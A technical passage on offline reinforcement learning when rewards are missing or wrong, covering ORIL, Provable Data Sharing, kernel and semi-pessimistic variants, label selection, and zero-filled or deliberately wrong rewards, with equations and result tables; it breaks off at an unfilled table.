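A robotics laboratory may have a few dozen good demonstrations and thousands of old recordings without rewards. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced ORIL, a method that uses both. Its only information about reward is which trajectories are demonstrations, whereas some methods fit a reward model to recorded rewards.

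ORIL first trains a network $R(s)$ to distinguish states in demonstrations from states in the ungraded recordings. It then uses the network's output, which lies between 0 and 1, as the reward for every step in both datasets. Finally, it trains a policy on this data with critic-regularised regression, an offline reinforcement learning method that learns a Q-function from the estimated rewards and clones a recorded action only if the Q-function gives it a higher value than the action the current policy would take. Unlike plain cloning, ORIL can therefore reuse good stretches of otherwise poor recordings.

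The first step is the weak point, because the obvious training objective labels demonstration states 1 and all other states 0, which treats the ungraded recordings as failures. In Żołna and colleagues' robot-arm data, about a quarter of the 8,000 episodes for each task were successful, and each successful episode had a one in sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration. The objective would label the rest of the successes as failures. No two camera images are identical, so a flexible network can memorise the demonstrations and give 0 to everything else. The learner then gets no reward for successful behaviour in the ungraded recordings.

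Unlimited data would prevent the memorising, but the rewards would still be distorted. Suppose state A makes up 80% of demonstration states and 50% of ungraded ones, and state B makes up the other 20% and 50%. The best possible classifier, with equal weight on the two datasets, outputs $0.8/(0.8+0.5) \approx 0.62$ for A and $0.2/(0.2+0.5) \approx 0.29$ for B. But if demonstrations are typical successes, an ungraded state is four times as likely to come from a success if it is A than if it is B. A plan that reaches A a third of the time and otherwise earns nothing should therefore be better than one that always reaches B. Under the classifier's rewards, however, the first plan earns only 0.21 on average and the second earns 0.29.

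Positive-unlabelled learning corrects this by treating the ungraded data as a mixture. If a share $\eta$ of them are successes that resemble the demonstrations, then subtracting $\eta$ times the demonstrations' contribution from the ungraded data leaves the contribution of the failures. With $E_D$ for the average over demonstrations and $E_U$ for the average over ungraded data, the training loss becomes

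$$\eta\,E_D[-\log R] + E_U[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,E_D[-\log(1-R)]$$

This formula needs $\eta$, which the data do not identify. In the example, any share from 0 to 0.625 is consistent with the same two datasets. If the share is 0, failures look exactly like the ungraded data. If it is 0.25, A makes up 40% of failure states, and if it is 0.625, A never occurs in failures. A higher share is impossible because the successes alone would then contain more of A than the ungraded data do. Assuming that A never occurs in failures would fix the share at 0.625, but the data cannot confirm that assumption. Even the upper limit depends on the demonstrations being a fair sample of all successes. Żołna and colleagues ensured this by drawing them at random, but a laboratory whose demonstrations come from one skilled operator could not rely on having a fair sample.

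The policy may still be identifiable. With unlimited data and any possible share $\eta$ above zero, the loss is smallest at $R = 1.6\eta$ for A and $R = 0.4\eta$ for B. Changing $\eta$ rescales all the rewards by the same factor, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With finite data, the network does not reach this solution, and the choice of $\eta$ can affect the result. Żołna and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5 for every task, so their experiments do not show how much a wrong value worsens the results. They also limited memorisation by distorting the training images and fitting the reward model to only half of the ungraded data.

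These precautions improved returns. On a task in which a robot arm slides a block, giving every demonstration state a reward of 1 and every other state 0 led to an average return of 58. Cloning the demonstrations reached 181, ORIL reached 214, and the same offline method with the true rewards reached 312. On all four robot-arm tasks, ORIL beat both cloning the demonstrations alone and cloning all the data. On nine other simulated control tasks, it was best on five, about level with the better form of cloning on three, and behind on one. ORIL was also less sensitive to poor data than cloning everything. When Żołna and colleagues doubled the data for a walking task by adding poor episodes, the score from cloning everything fell from 396 to 248, while ORIL's went from 829 to 836.

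## Predicting missing rewards from a labelled subset

ORIL has to infer rewards solely from knowing that some trajectories are demonstrations. The task is easier when part of the log contains real rewards. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes such a log from a treatment for Parkinson's disease. An implanted stimulator records a patient's brain signals every second, but the reward, a score for slowness of movement, arrives only every two minutes. Five hours and twenty minutes of treatment therefore give 160 steps with a reward and about 19,000 without.

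Here the clock time determines which rewards go unrecorded, so they are missing at random. With enough labelled steps (steps with a recorded reward), a learner could find the average reward of every state-action pair in the log. There are only 160 labelled steps, so it matters how much the steps without rewards can help. Those steps contain a lot of information about how brain signals respond to stimulation, but very little about how well the patient moves.

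### Why simple reward prediction fails

The obvious method is to fit a regression to the labelled data that predicts the reward from the state and action. The learner uses it to fill in the reward on every reward-free step, then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on both datasets as if all the rewards were real.

This can undo the protection that pessimism gives, because the filled-in steps count as records and shrink the penalty even though they contain no new evidence about the reward. Take the earlier log of 998 records of L and 2 of R, in which both records of R happened to earn 1 although R earns only 0.2 on average. Suppose that only the reward, not the next state, shows whether an action worked. The regression predicts about 0.9 for L and 1 for R. On the labelled log alone, the penalty of 1.05 on R keeps the learner from picking it. If we add 10,000 reward-free records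 of R, each with a predicted reward of 1, the penalty on R drops to 0.015 and its score rises to 0.985. The learner now picks R, and adding more such records would raise R's score further.

Computing the penalty on the predicted reward from labelled records alone fixes this. R's penalty then stays at 1.05 however many reward-free records there are.

### Provable Data Sharing

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee, Provable Data Sharing (PDS). Their analysis assumes a linear MDP, which is a Markov decision process where $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$ of each state and action determine both the reward and the dynamics:

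$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta, \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\omega(s')$$

The vector $\theta$ and the function $\omega$ are unknown, and every feature vector has length at most 1. A world with few enough states to list fits this form if each state-action pair has its own feature.

PDS first estimates $\theta$ from the $N_0$ labelled steps by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty $\nu$ on large coefficients. With $\phi_i$ for the features of labelled step $i$ and $r_i$ for its reward,

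$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N_0} (\phi_i^\top\theta - r_i)^2 + \nu\|\theta\|^2, \qquad \Lambda = \nu I + \sum_{i=1}^{N_0} \phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ records how much labelled data there is in each direction of feature space. A standard result then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $\theta$ lies in the ellipsoid

$$(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \Lambda\, (\theta - \hat\theta) \le \alpha^2$$

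where the width $\alpha$ is about $r_{\max}\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with many labelled steps and long in directions with few. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no $\theta$ inside it can change the predicted reward of a state-action pair by more than $\alpha\,\sigma(s,a)$, where $\sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$. PDS therefore uses the penalised reward

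$$\tilde r(s,a) = \max\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta - \alpha\,\sigma(s,a),\; 0\}$$

which is a lower bound on the true reward as long as rewards are never negative.

Suppose there are three features and $\nu = 1$. The labelled set has 100 steps with features $(1,0,0)$, 100 with $(0,1,0)$ and none that involve the third feature. Then $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries 101, 101 and 1. A pair with features $(1,0,0)$ has $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.10$. A pair with features $(0,0,1)$ has $\sigma = 1$, and its penalised reward is 0.

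In its second phase, PDS fills in the penalised rewards on both datasets and runs pessimistic value iteration, which works like the backward multi-step method described earlier. This algorithm subtracts its own penalty for uncertainty about what follows an action, and calculates that penalty from all the data.

The theorem covers a slightly different version of the method, which searches the ellipsoid for the $\theta$ with the lowest estimated value. That search takes a lot of computation, so Hu and colleagues recommend the penalised reward above as a substitute that is still pessimistic.

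### Dynamics error and reward error

A short argument shows how the loss splits. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\hat\pi$ for the learned one. Since $\tilde r$ is never above $r$,

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J_r(\pi^*) - J_{\tilde r}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_{\tilde r}(\pi^*) - J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the learner underestimates the rewards that the best policy collects. Only labelled data can reduce it. The second is the loss of an offline learner that knows its reward function, $\tilde r$, and is uncertain only about the dynamics, so every recorded step helps reduce it.

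The PDS theorem puts numbers on the two parts, with the dynamics error first. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the loss from any starting state is at most

$$2c\,d^{3/2}\,\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\zeta_1}{C_0^\dagger N_0 + C_1^\dagger N_1}} \;+\; 4d\,\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\zeta_2}{C_0^\dagger N_0}}$$

- $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of labelled and reward-free steps.
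- $C_0^\dagger$ and $C_1^\dagger$ measure how well each dataset covers the best policy. $C^\dagger$ is the largest number $C$ for which the data's average of $\phi\phi^\top$ is at least $C$ times the best policy's average in every direction. If each state-action pair has its own feature, this is the inverse of the concentrability coefficient, so here larger is better.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $d$ the number of features and $c$ a constant that does not depend on the problem.
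- $\zeta_1 = \log\frac{4d(N_0+N_1)}{(1-\gamma)\delta}$ and $\zeta_2 = \log\frac{2dN_0}{\delta}$ change slowly with the amount of data.

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled and 9,000 reward-free steps with equal coverage. Using all 10,000 steps instead of only the labelled ones reduces the first term to about $\sqrt{1{,}000/10{,}000}$, or 32%, of its value and leaves the second term unchanged. The logarithm $\zeta_1$ grows a little, which makes the figure about 34% for $d = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

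The dynamics term has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because an error in one step's reward affects only that step, whereas an error about where an action leads affects every later reward. For $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term starts out more than 150 times as large as the second, so in this example the bound shrinks to about a third. Reward-free data would keep helping until there were roughly 25,000 times as many steps in total as labelled ones. This figure probably overstates the benefit of reward-free data, because it compares two upper bounds and the first may be loose. Hu and colleagues point out that the known lower bound on the dynamics error grows only as $(1-\gamma)^{-1.5}$.

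With infinite reward-free data that cover the best policy, the first term vanishes. Each relevant policy's expected discounted total of features, $\psi^\pi$, is then known, so $\theta$ is the only unknown in the policy's return, $\psi^{\pi\top}\theta$. Choosing a policy is now a bandit problem, a single choice among options with uncertain payoffs and no later states. Hu and colleagues observe that the second term is what one would get for a linear bandit with payoffs between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

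Some error of this kind is unavoidable. If one action has mean reward 0.5 and another has mean reward either $0.5+\epsilon$ or $0.5-\epsilon$, telling the two cases apart takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labelled records, and reward-free records do not help. With $N_0$ labelled records, no algorithm can therefore guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{N_0}$.

Hu and colleagues also sketch a hard case meant to match their bound exactly. It has one state and many actions, of which $d$ are optimal. The recorded rewards make the optimal actions look as poor as the confidence limits allow and the others look as good as they allow, so each inequality in the proof becomes an equality. The sketch is not a complete proof because its feature vectors are longer than the theorem permits. Even a complete version would only show that the analysis of PDS cannot be improved for one unlucky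 dataset, and a different algorithm might still do better.

### How PDS performed

Outside linear MDPs there is no exact ellipsoid, so the practical version trains ten reward networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It takes the lowest of the ten predictions, subtracts $k$ standard deviations and replaces negative results with 0. The multiplier $k$ is 25 times the fraction by which the average predicted reward is lower on the reward-free data than on the labelled data. If the averages are 1.8 and 2, $k$ is 2.5. Because $k$ is calculated from the same predictions it is supposed to correct, it is 0 if the networks wrongly predict high rewards throughout the reward-free data.

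Hu and colleagues tested PDS on simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The table shows results with 50,000 labelled and 100,000 reward-free steps. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy. All methods use implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that never evaluates unrecorded actions, and differ only in the rewards they assign to the reward-free steps.

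| Robot | Labelled data | Reward-free data | Zero rewards | Plain prediction | PDS | True rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | Medium | Medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker | Medium | Medium | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
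| Walker | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

As the theory would suggest, plain prediction did worst when the labelled data came from an expert and the reward-free data came from a random policy. A reward model trained only on good behaviour has no examples of bad behaviour to learn from. Among the methods without access to the true rewards, PDS scored best in eight of ten settings, including four further settings with more reward-free data.

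The last column is odd, though, because PDS equalled or beat training with the true rewards in all ten settings, once by 101.4 to 15.8. Predicted rewards cannot be more accurate than the true ones, so the scores depend on more than how well each method handles uncertainty about the reward.

Results were more mixed when the reward-free data came from other tasks. In four robot-arm tasks, opening and closing doors and drawers, PDS averaged 119.1, compared with 105.5 for plain prediction and 52.4 for the labelled data alone. Most of its lead over plain prediction came from a single task. In mazes, PDS was clearly ahead in one of four settings, scoring 53.2 against 20.2 for plain prediction. In that setting, Hu and colleagues had assigned each trajectory to the task whose goal was nearest to where it ended, so the labelled and reward-free data covered different areas.

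Better training narrows the gap between reward prediction and PDS but does not always close it. In separate runs, Hu and colleagues varied the reward network's size, its training time and the number of networks. With labelled random data and reward-free expert data, the best variants came within four points of PDS. With labelled expert data and reward-free random data for the walker, the best variant scored 39.6 and PDS scored 77.6. PDS scored only 39.5 on that task in the main experiment, so comparisons are only meaningful within each set of runs.

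### Replacing the features with a kernel

PDS needs features in which the reward and dynamics are exactly linear, and these are rarely available. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) replaces them with a kernel, a function $k(z,z')$ that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The algorithm keeps its two phases, but it uses kernel ridge regression to predict the reward of a new pair from the rewards of similar labelled pairs. The penalty depends on how similar those pairs are to the new one.

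Suppose all 99 labelled records are of the same pair, each pair has similarity 1 to itself, and $\nu = 1$. A new pair with similarity $\kappa$ to the labelled one gets a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{1 - 0.99\kappa^2}$. The square root is 0.10 for the labelled pair itself, 0.45 for a pair with similarity 0.9, and 1 for a pair with similarity 0.

Lai and colleagues also work with a fixed horizon of $H$ steps instead of discounting, and split the data into $H$ parts, one for each step. The estimate of what follows a step then comes from different data than the regression that uses it. This independence removes a factor of $\sqrt d$ from the dynamics term, but each regression has only $1/H$ of the data, which adds a factor of $\sqrt H$. For a kernel that amounts to $d$ features, the bound is of order

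$$H\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_{\text{lab}}}} + H^{5/2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_{\text{free}}}}$$

where $N_{\text{lab}}$ and $N_{\text{free}}$ count whole trajectories with and without rewards. Splitting pays off only if there are more features than steps. With a horizon of 100, it halves the dynamics term for 400 features and doubles it for 25.

These rates require a stronger coverage assumption, that the data vary by at least a minimum amount in every direction of feature space, including directions that the best policy never uses. Lai and colleagues show that this assumption fails for common kernels, which have infinitely many directions, because feature vectors of finite norm cannot vary by a minimum amount in all of them. Their general bound still holds for these kernels, but it no longer implies a particular rate. In a small artificial problem, the learned policy's value nevertheless followed the predicted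 $1/\sqrt{N}$ pattern in both kinds of data. On CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, the kernel version generally beat linear, quadratic and cubic features when there were at most 500 reward-free trajectories, and by more when there were at most 100.

### Penalising only the reward

Semi-pessimistic pseudo-labelling (SPL), the method of Zhu and colleagues, keeps the penalty on the reward and drops the one on the dynamics. It fills in the penalised rewards, then runs an ordinary offline algorithm with no further pessimism. Dropping the dynamics penalty makes the method much simpler, because that penalty has to account for uncertainty that accumulates over repeated Q-function updates. Simplicity matters for an implanted device with little computing power.

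In exchange, SPL needs better coverage than PDS. The labelled data must cover the best policy, and the labelled and reward-free data together must cover every policy, a condition Zhu and colleagues call semi-coverage. This is plausible when the reward-free set is large and varied, but more data from a narrow policy will not produce it. They also describe a variant that restores a penalty on the dynamics and needs the data to cover only the best policy. In their tests, this variant beat SPL when the reward-free data came from a nearly optimal policy and did worse than SPL when they came from a nearly random one.

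Zhu and colleagues' bound splits the loss the same way as the PDS bound, and with unlimited reward-free data only the reward error remains. Unlike PDS, SPL also uses reward-free data to reduce the reward error. It first trains a flexible model, such as a random forest, on the labelled rewards. It then fits two linear regressions, one to the flexible model's errors on the labelled data and one to its predictions on the reward-free data, and adds the two.

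This helps because the mix of states in a small labelled sample depends on chance. Suppose the linear model is a single average reward, and rewards have a variance of 9 between states and a noise variance of 1. From 100 labelled steps alone, the average has a standard error of $\sqrt{10/100} \approx 0.32$. If the flexible model captures the differences between states perfectly and there are 10,000 reward-free steps, the standard error falls to $\sqrt{1/100 + 9/10{,}000} \approx 0.10$.

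The gain is possible only when the linear model fits the reward imperfectly and the flexible model captures part of what it misses. In a linear MDP the fit is exact, so there is no gain, consistent with the PDS analysis. In SPL, the gain is largest when the linear model fits worst, but the penalised reward is then a lower bound on a poor approximation and may exceed the true reward. The two regressions combine correctly only if both datasets have a similar mix of states and actions, or if the linear model fits well across both.

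In the Parkinson's application, Zhu and colleagues fitted models to one patient's data and simulated a log in which the stimulator switched at random between a high and a low current. They repeated this 200 times. Learning from the 160 labelled steps alone gave an average total reward of −1198, or −1179 with penalised rewards. Plain prediction gave −1166, PDS −1142 and SPL −1124. Random switching between two actions provides the broad coverage that SPL needs, so the conditions favoured SPL in the comparison with PDS.

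### When the labels miss the states that matter

If no labelled step resembles what the best policy does, $C_0^\dagger$ is 0 and the second term of the PDS bound is infinite, however much reward-free data there is. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and whether it can depends on the assumed form of the reward. In the example with three features, the labelled set contains no pair with features $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. If the reward is linear, the reward for this pair is still the average of the two labelled ones, and the pair's $\sigma$ is only 0.07, but labelled data elsewhere cannot confirm that linearity holds there. For a pair with features $(0,0,1)$, any reward is consistent with the labels, even under linearity.

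A penalised reward makes the learner avoid such a pair, which is safe but may forgo reward. If the reward-free data show how to reach a valuable goal but no labelled trajectory reaches it, PDS will assign the goal no value. Collecting reward labels at the goal is a better solution.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study which steps to label when each label costs money or effort. They write the reward part of the bound as

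$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{E_{\pi^*}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy visits. The ideal choice is therefore to label steps that reduce uncertainty along the best policy's path. Nobody knows that path in advance, so their method, SURE, approximates it. It fits a penalised reward model to the labels collected so far, learns a policy and finds the recorded steps with the highest estimated values. It then asks for a label on a step that is both uncertain and likely to lead to those high-value steps, and repeats the process.

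In an experiment on a maze with 2 million recorded steps, SURE had to label 0.20% of the states to reach 95% of the return available with full labels, compared with 2.25% for random choice. Choosing by uncertainty alone took 1.96%, because many uncertain states lay far from any good route. Choosing only by how well a state led to high-value steps took 1.46%, since early value estimates can be wrong. On a simulated running robot, SURE needed 0.71% and random choice 7.06%. SURE requires someone who can score individual steps on request, and it has to learn a new policy after each label.

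The best choice of labels also depends on what the learner does with the steps that remain unlabelled. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examined small problems in which every unlabelled state gets a reward of zero. The most useful labels were on states along good paths, on nearby states from which the agent could recover after a slip, and on traps and other states with penalties. No simple rule found these states in every problem. With half of the states labelled, random choice scored 0.7 out of 1 in a task with two rooms and a doorway, while labelling the most visited states scored 0.2. Random choice did worse in a task with a cliff, where it averaged −1,236, compared with −87 for labelling the states that the current policy visits. Traps needed early labels because a reward of zero made them look harmless. Under a penalised reward, a trap unlike anything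 in the labelled set already gets the lowest possible reward, so labels are more useful on the routes that a good policy might take.

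## Why constant or wrong rewards can still give good policies

With very few labels, PDS gives nearly every reward-free step a reward of zero, because its penalty outweighs the predicted reward. A much simpler method, from *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), fits no reward model and gives every reward-free step the lowest reward possible in the task. The resulting policies were often better than those trained with learned rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced every reward in the log with zeros, with random numbers, or with the true reward multiplied by −1, and many of the policies were still good. These rewards were uninformative or misleading, so the useful information must have come from elsewhere in the log.

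### Filling in the lowest reward

Yu and colleagues' method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), shifts the rewards so that the lowest is 0, writes 0 on every step with a missing reward, and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on all the data. Let $f(s,a)$ be the share of records for the state-action pair $(s,a)$ that have a real reward. The pair's average reward in the combined data is $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. If $f$ is the same everywhere, the zeros shrink all rewards by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same.

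In the two-action problem, L earns 0.9 on average and R earns 0.2. Suppose the log has 500 labelled and 4,500 reward-free records of each action. The labelled fraction $f$ is then 0.1 for both, so filling in zeros lowers the averages to 0.09 and 0.02, and L still ranks first. If there are instead 9,500 reward-free records of L and 500 of R, $f$ is 0.05 for L and 0.5 for R. The averages become 0.045 and 0.1, so the learner picks R. The zeros lower L's average more because L has more reward-free records.

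### The three terms of the guarantee

Write $\pi_\beta$ for the behaviour policy of the combined data and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that UDS learns. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_\beta) - B - E + \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}D(\hat\pi,\pi_\beta)$$

where $B$ is the reward bias, $E$ is the sampling error and the last term is the policy improvement. The proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state.

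The reward bias is

$$B = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a) - d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)$$

The product $(1-f)\,r$ is the reward that the zeros erase at a pair, so $B$ is large when the zeros erase a lot of reward at pairs that the recorded agents visited and the learned policy avoids. In the second log above, the recorded behaviour earns 0.836 on average. The zeros erase 0.855 per record of L and 0.1 per record of R, so $B$ is 0.686 for a learner that takes R. On the filled-in data, R earns 0.05 more than the recorded behaviour. R's true average reward is therefore $0.836 - 0.686 + 0.05 = 0.2$.

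The sampling error $E$ grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of records in the states the policy visits. Every reward-free step reduces $E$.

The improvement term comes from the offline algorithm, which maximises the estimated return minus $\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}D$, a penalty for departing from $\pi_\beta$. The penalty is zero for $\pi_\beta$, so the learned policy's estimated return must exceed that of $\pi_\beta$ by at least the learned policy's penalty.

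This guarantee is weaker than the PDS bound, which compares the learned policy with the best one. The UDS guarantee compares it only with the average behaviour in the combined data, and adding recordings of poor behaviour lowers that average.

### When zero-filling should help

Yu and colleagues identify three favourable cases. In the first, someone labels a random sample of one large dataset, so $f$ is constant. The reward bias is then the recorded behaviour's return minus the learned policy's, all multiplied by $(1-f)$. This is negative whenever the learned policy improves on the recorded behaviour, so more data reduce the sampling error without any drawback.

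In the second case, the effect of the zeros depends on the quality of the two datasets. If the labelled data come from an expert and the reward-free data are poor, replacing the missing rewards with zeros loses little, because those rewards were low anyway. If the reward-free data are much better than the labelled data, the replacement loses a lot of reward, but adding the reward-free data improves the combined behaviour $\pi_\beta$, and a cautious algorithm stays close to it.

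The third case is a long task with a very large reward-free dataset. Sampling error grows with the square of the effective horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, while reward bias grows only linearly with $H$. Cancelling one factor of $H$ in the sampling error requires on the order of $H^2$ times as many records per state in the combined data as in the labelled data. For $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 10,000 times as many, but the largest ratio in the hopper experiments below is about 100.

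Zero-filling should fail when the labelled data are mediocre but already varied and the reward-free data are no better. The reward-free steps then add little coverage, but their zeros still distort the rewards. It should also fail when there are too few reward-free steps to reduce the sampling error much.

### Reweighting the reward-free steps

A learner can reduce the bias by weighting some reward-free steps more heavily than others while leaving their rewards at zero. Yu and colleagues derive that, for reward bias alone, the best mix of labelled and reward-free data contains each state-action pair in proportion to $\sqrt{d_L(s,a)\,d^{\pi}(s,a)}$, where $d_L$ is the pair's share of the labelled data and $d^\pi$ is its share of the learned policy's visits. A pair with shares of 4% and 16% gets a relative weight of 8%, and a pair missing from either gets none. The best mix still favours pairs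 that the learned policy visits when sampling error is also taken into account.

These frequencies are hard to estimate offline, so the practical version uses an existing rule, conservative data sharing. This rule takes a pessimistic Q-value for each reward-free step and subtracts a threshold, such as the median Q-value in the labelled data. A sigmoid function turns the difference into a weight between 0 and 1. A step at the threshold gets a weight of 0.5, and steps well below it have almost no influence.

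### How UDS performed

The table shows Yu and colleagues' results on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward fast without falling. The data include 10,000 steps labelled with rewards and about a million without. All methods use conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data.

| Labelled data | Reward-free data | Labelled data only | UDS | Reweighted UDS | True rewards |
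| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

UDS beat training on the labelled data alone in five of the seven settings. In the second row, true rewards did no better than zeros, so the harm came from adding mediocre behaviour, not from wrong labels, and reweighting removed it. In the fourth row, where the labelled data was mediocre and the extra data was random, UDS failed as predicted.

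In the last row, the zeros are wrong for almost all of the good behaviour in the log, yet UDS reached 95.9. The combined data are 99% expert, so a policy can do well by staying close to them. UDS did worse with less expert data. With 100,000 expert steps instead of a million, it scored 81.8 in a separate run, and with 10,000 it scored 10.0, while the true rewards scored 71.9. This may partly explain why zero rewards scored only 4.3 in Hu and colleagues' version of this setting, which had just twice as many reward-free steps as labelled ones, though they also used a different offline algorithm.

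UDS often beat learned reward models too. With 10,000 expert labels and a million medium steps, it scored 64.4, against 51.7 for reward prediction. Yu and colleagues attribute this to learned models overrating some steps, which training to maximise reward then makes the policy favour, whereas a reward of zero can only underrate a step. With 20,000 expert labels the gap nearly closed, at 99.2 for UDS and 96.7 for reward prediction.

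In a medium-sized maze, UDS scored 82.7, compared with 17.2 for training on the labelled data alone and 0 for reward prediction. But the reward in this maze is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so the zeros UDS assigned to the unlabelled data were correct for nearly every step.

Yu and colleagues tested wrong zeros more directly on four robot-arm tasks, opening and closing a door and a drawer. Each task borrowed the other tasks' recordings as reward-free data. They stress that about 60% of the borrowed data were successes, so most of the zeros were wrong. UDS still succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 41% for reward prediction and 33% for the labelled data alone. Reweighting raised UDS to 71%.

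The results behind that average vary widely by task, because the door and drawer start out closed in the other tasks' recordings. For closing the door, 99% of the borrowed data were successes, and UDS succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 99% for reward prediction. For opening the drawer, almost none of the borrowed data were successes, so the zeros were nearly all correct. For closing the drawer, training on the labelled data alone gave a 99% success rate. Opening the door is the only task where UDS clearly helped despite many wrong zeros. About half of the borrowed data for that task were successes, and UDS raised the success rate from 15% to 52%, with a wide margin of error.

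Yu and colleagues also filtered the borrowed data to vary its success rate. UDS averaged 21% when 5% of the data was successful, 54% when half was, and 57% when 90% was. UDS therefore did worst when its zero rewards were most accurate, which suggests that the behaviour in the data mattered more than the reward labels.

### Deliberately wrong rewards

Li and colleagues tested this directly by leaving no correct rewards in the log. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. The table shows scores for one of them, ATAC, which trains a policy to do well under a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its value. "Medium-replay" data come from many policies at different stages of training, and "medium-expert" data come from two policies.

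| Robot and data | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | True rewards | All zero | Random | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
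| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper data, the agents trained on wrong rewards all scored higher than both cloning and the agent trained on the true reward. The true reward includes a bonus for each step the robot stays upright, so the negated reward penalises each of those steps. The agent trained on negated rewards still stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data. Li and colleagues note that Shin, Dragan and Brown had already seen good policies from zero and random rewards. For expert data, Shin, Dragan and Brown had suggested that the reason was imitation, but imitation cannot explain scores far above those of the recorded behaviour.

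For the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the hopper or walker falls, but they kept those steps for the "true rewards" column. With those steps deleted there too, the true rewards scored 18.8 instead of 5.6 on the random hopper data, so most of the apparent advantage of zero rewards on that data came from the deletion.

Li and colleagues also tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, using true returns measured in the simulator, and then tested the chosen setting on new random seeds. The scores therefore show what well-tuned pessimism can achieve, but a user without access to true returns could not tune it this way.

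### A grid with lava and a key

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world. Touching a key earns 1, touching lava earns −1, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Recording stopped when the agent touched lava and otherwise continued to the end of the episode. The learner uses PEVI, a pessimistic method that works backward through the episode and is described in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from the lowest possible values and raises them only where the data support higher ones.

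Suppose, for illustration, that episodes last 10 steps and that the learner plans 20 steps ahead, counting each planned step without data as −1. An agent that reaches the key can stay there, so none of its planned steps after that lack data. Random rewards between 0 and 1 average about 0.5 per recorded step.

| Path | Steps without data | Value with zero rewards | With random rewards | With negated rewards |
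| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
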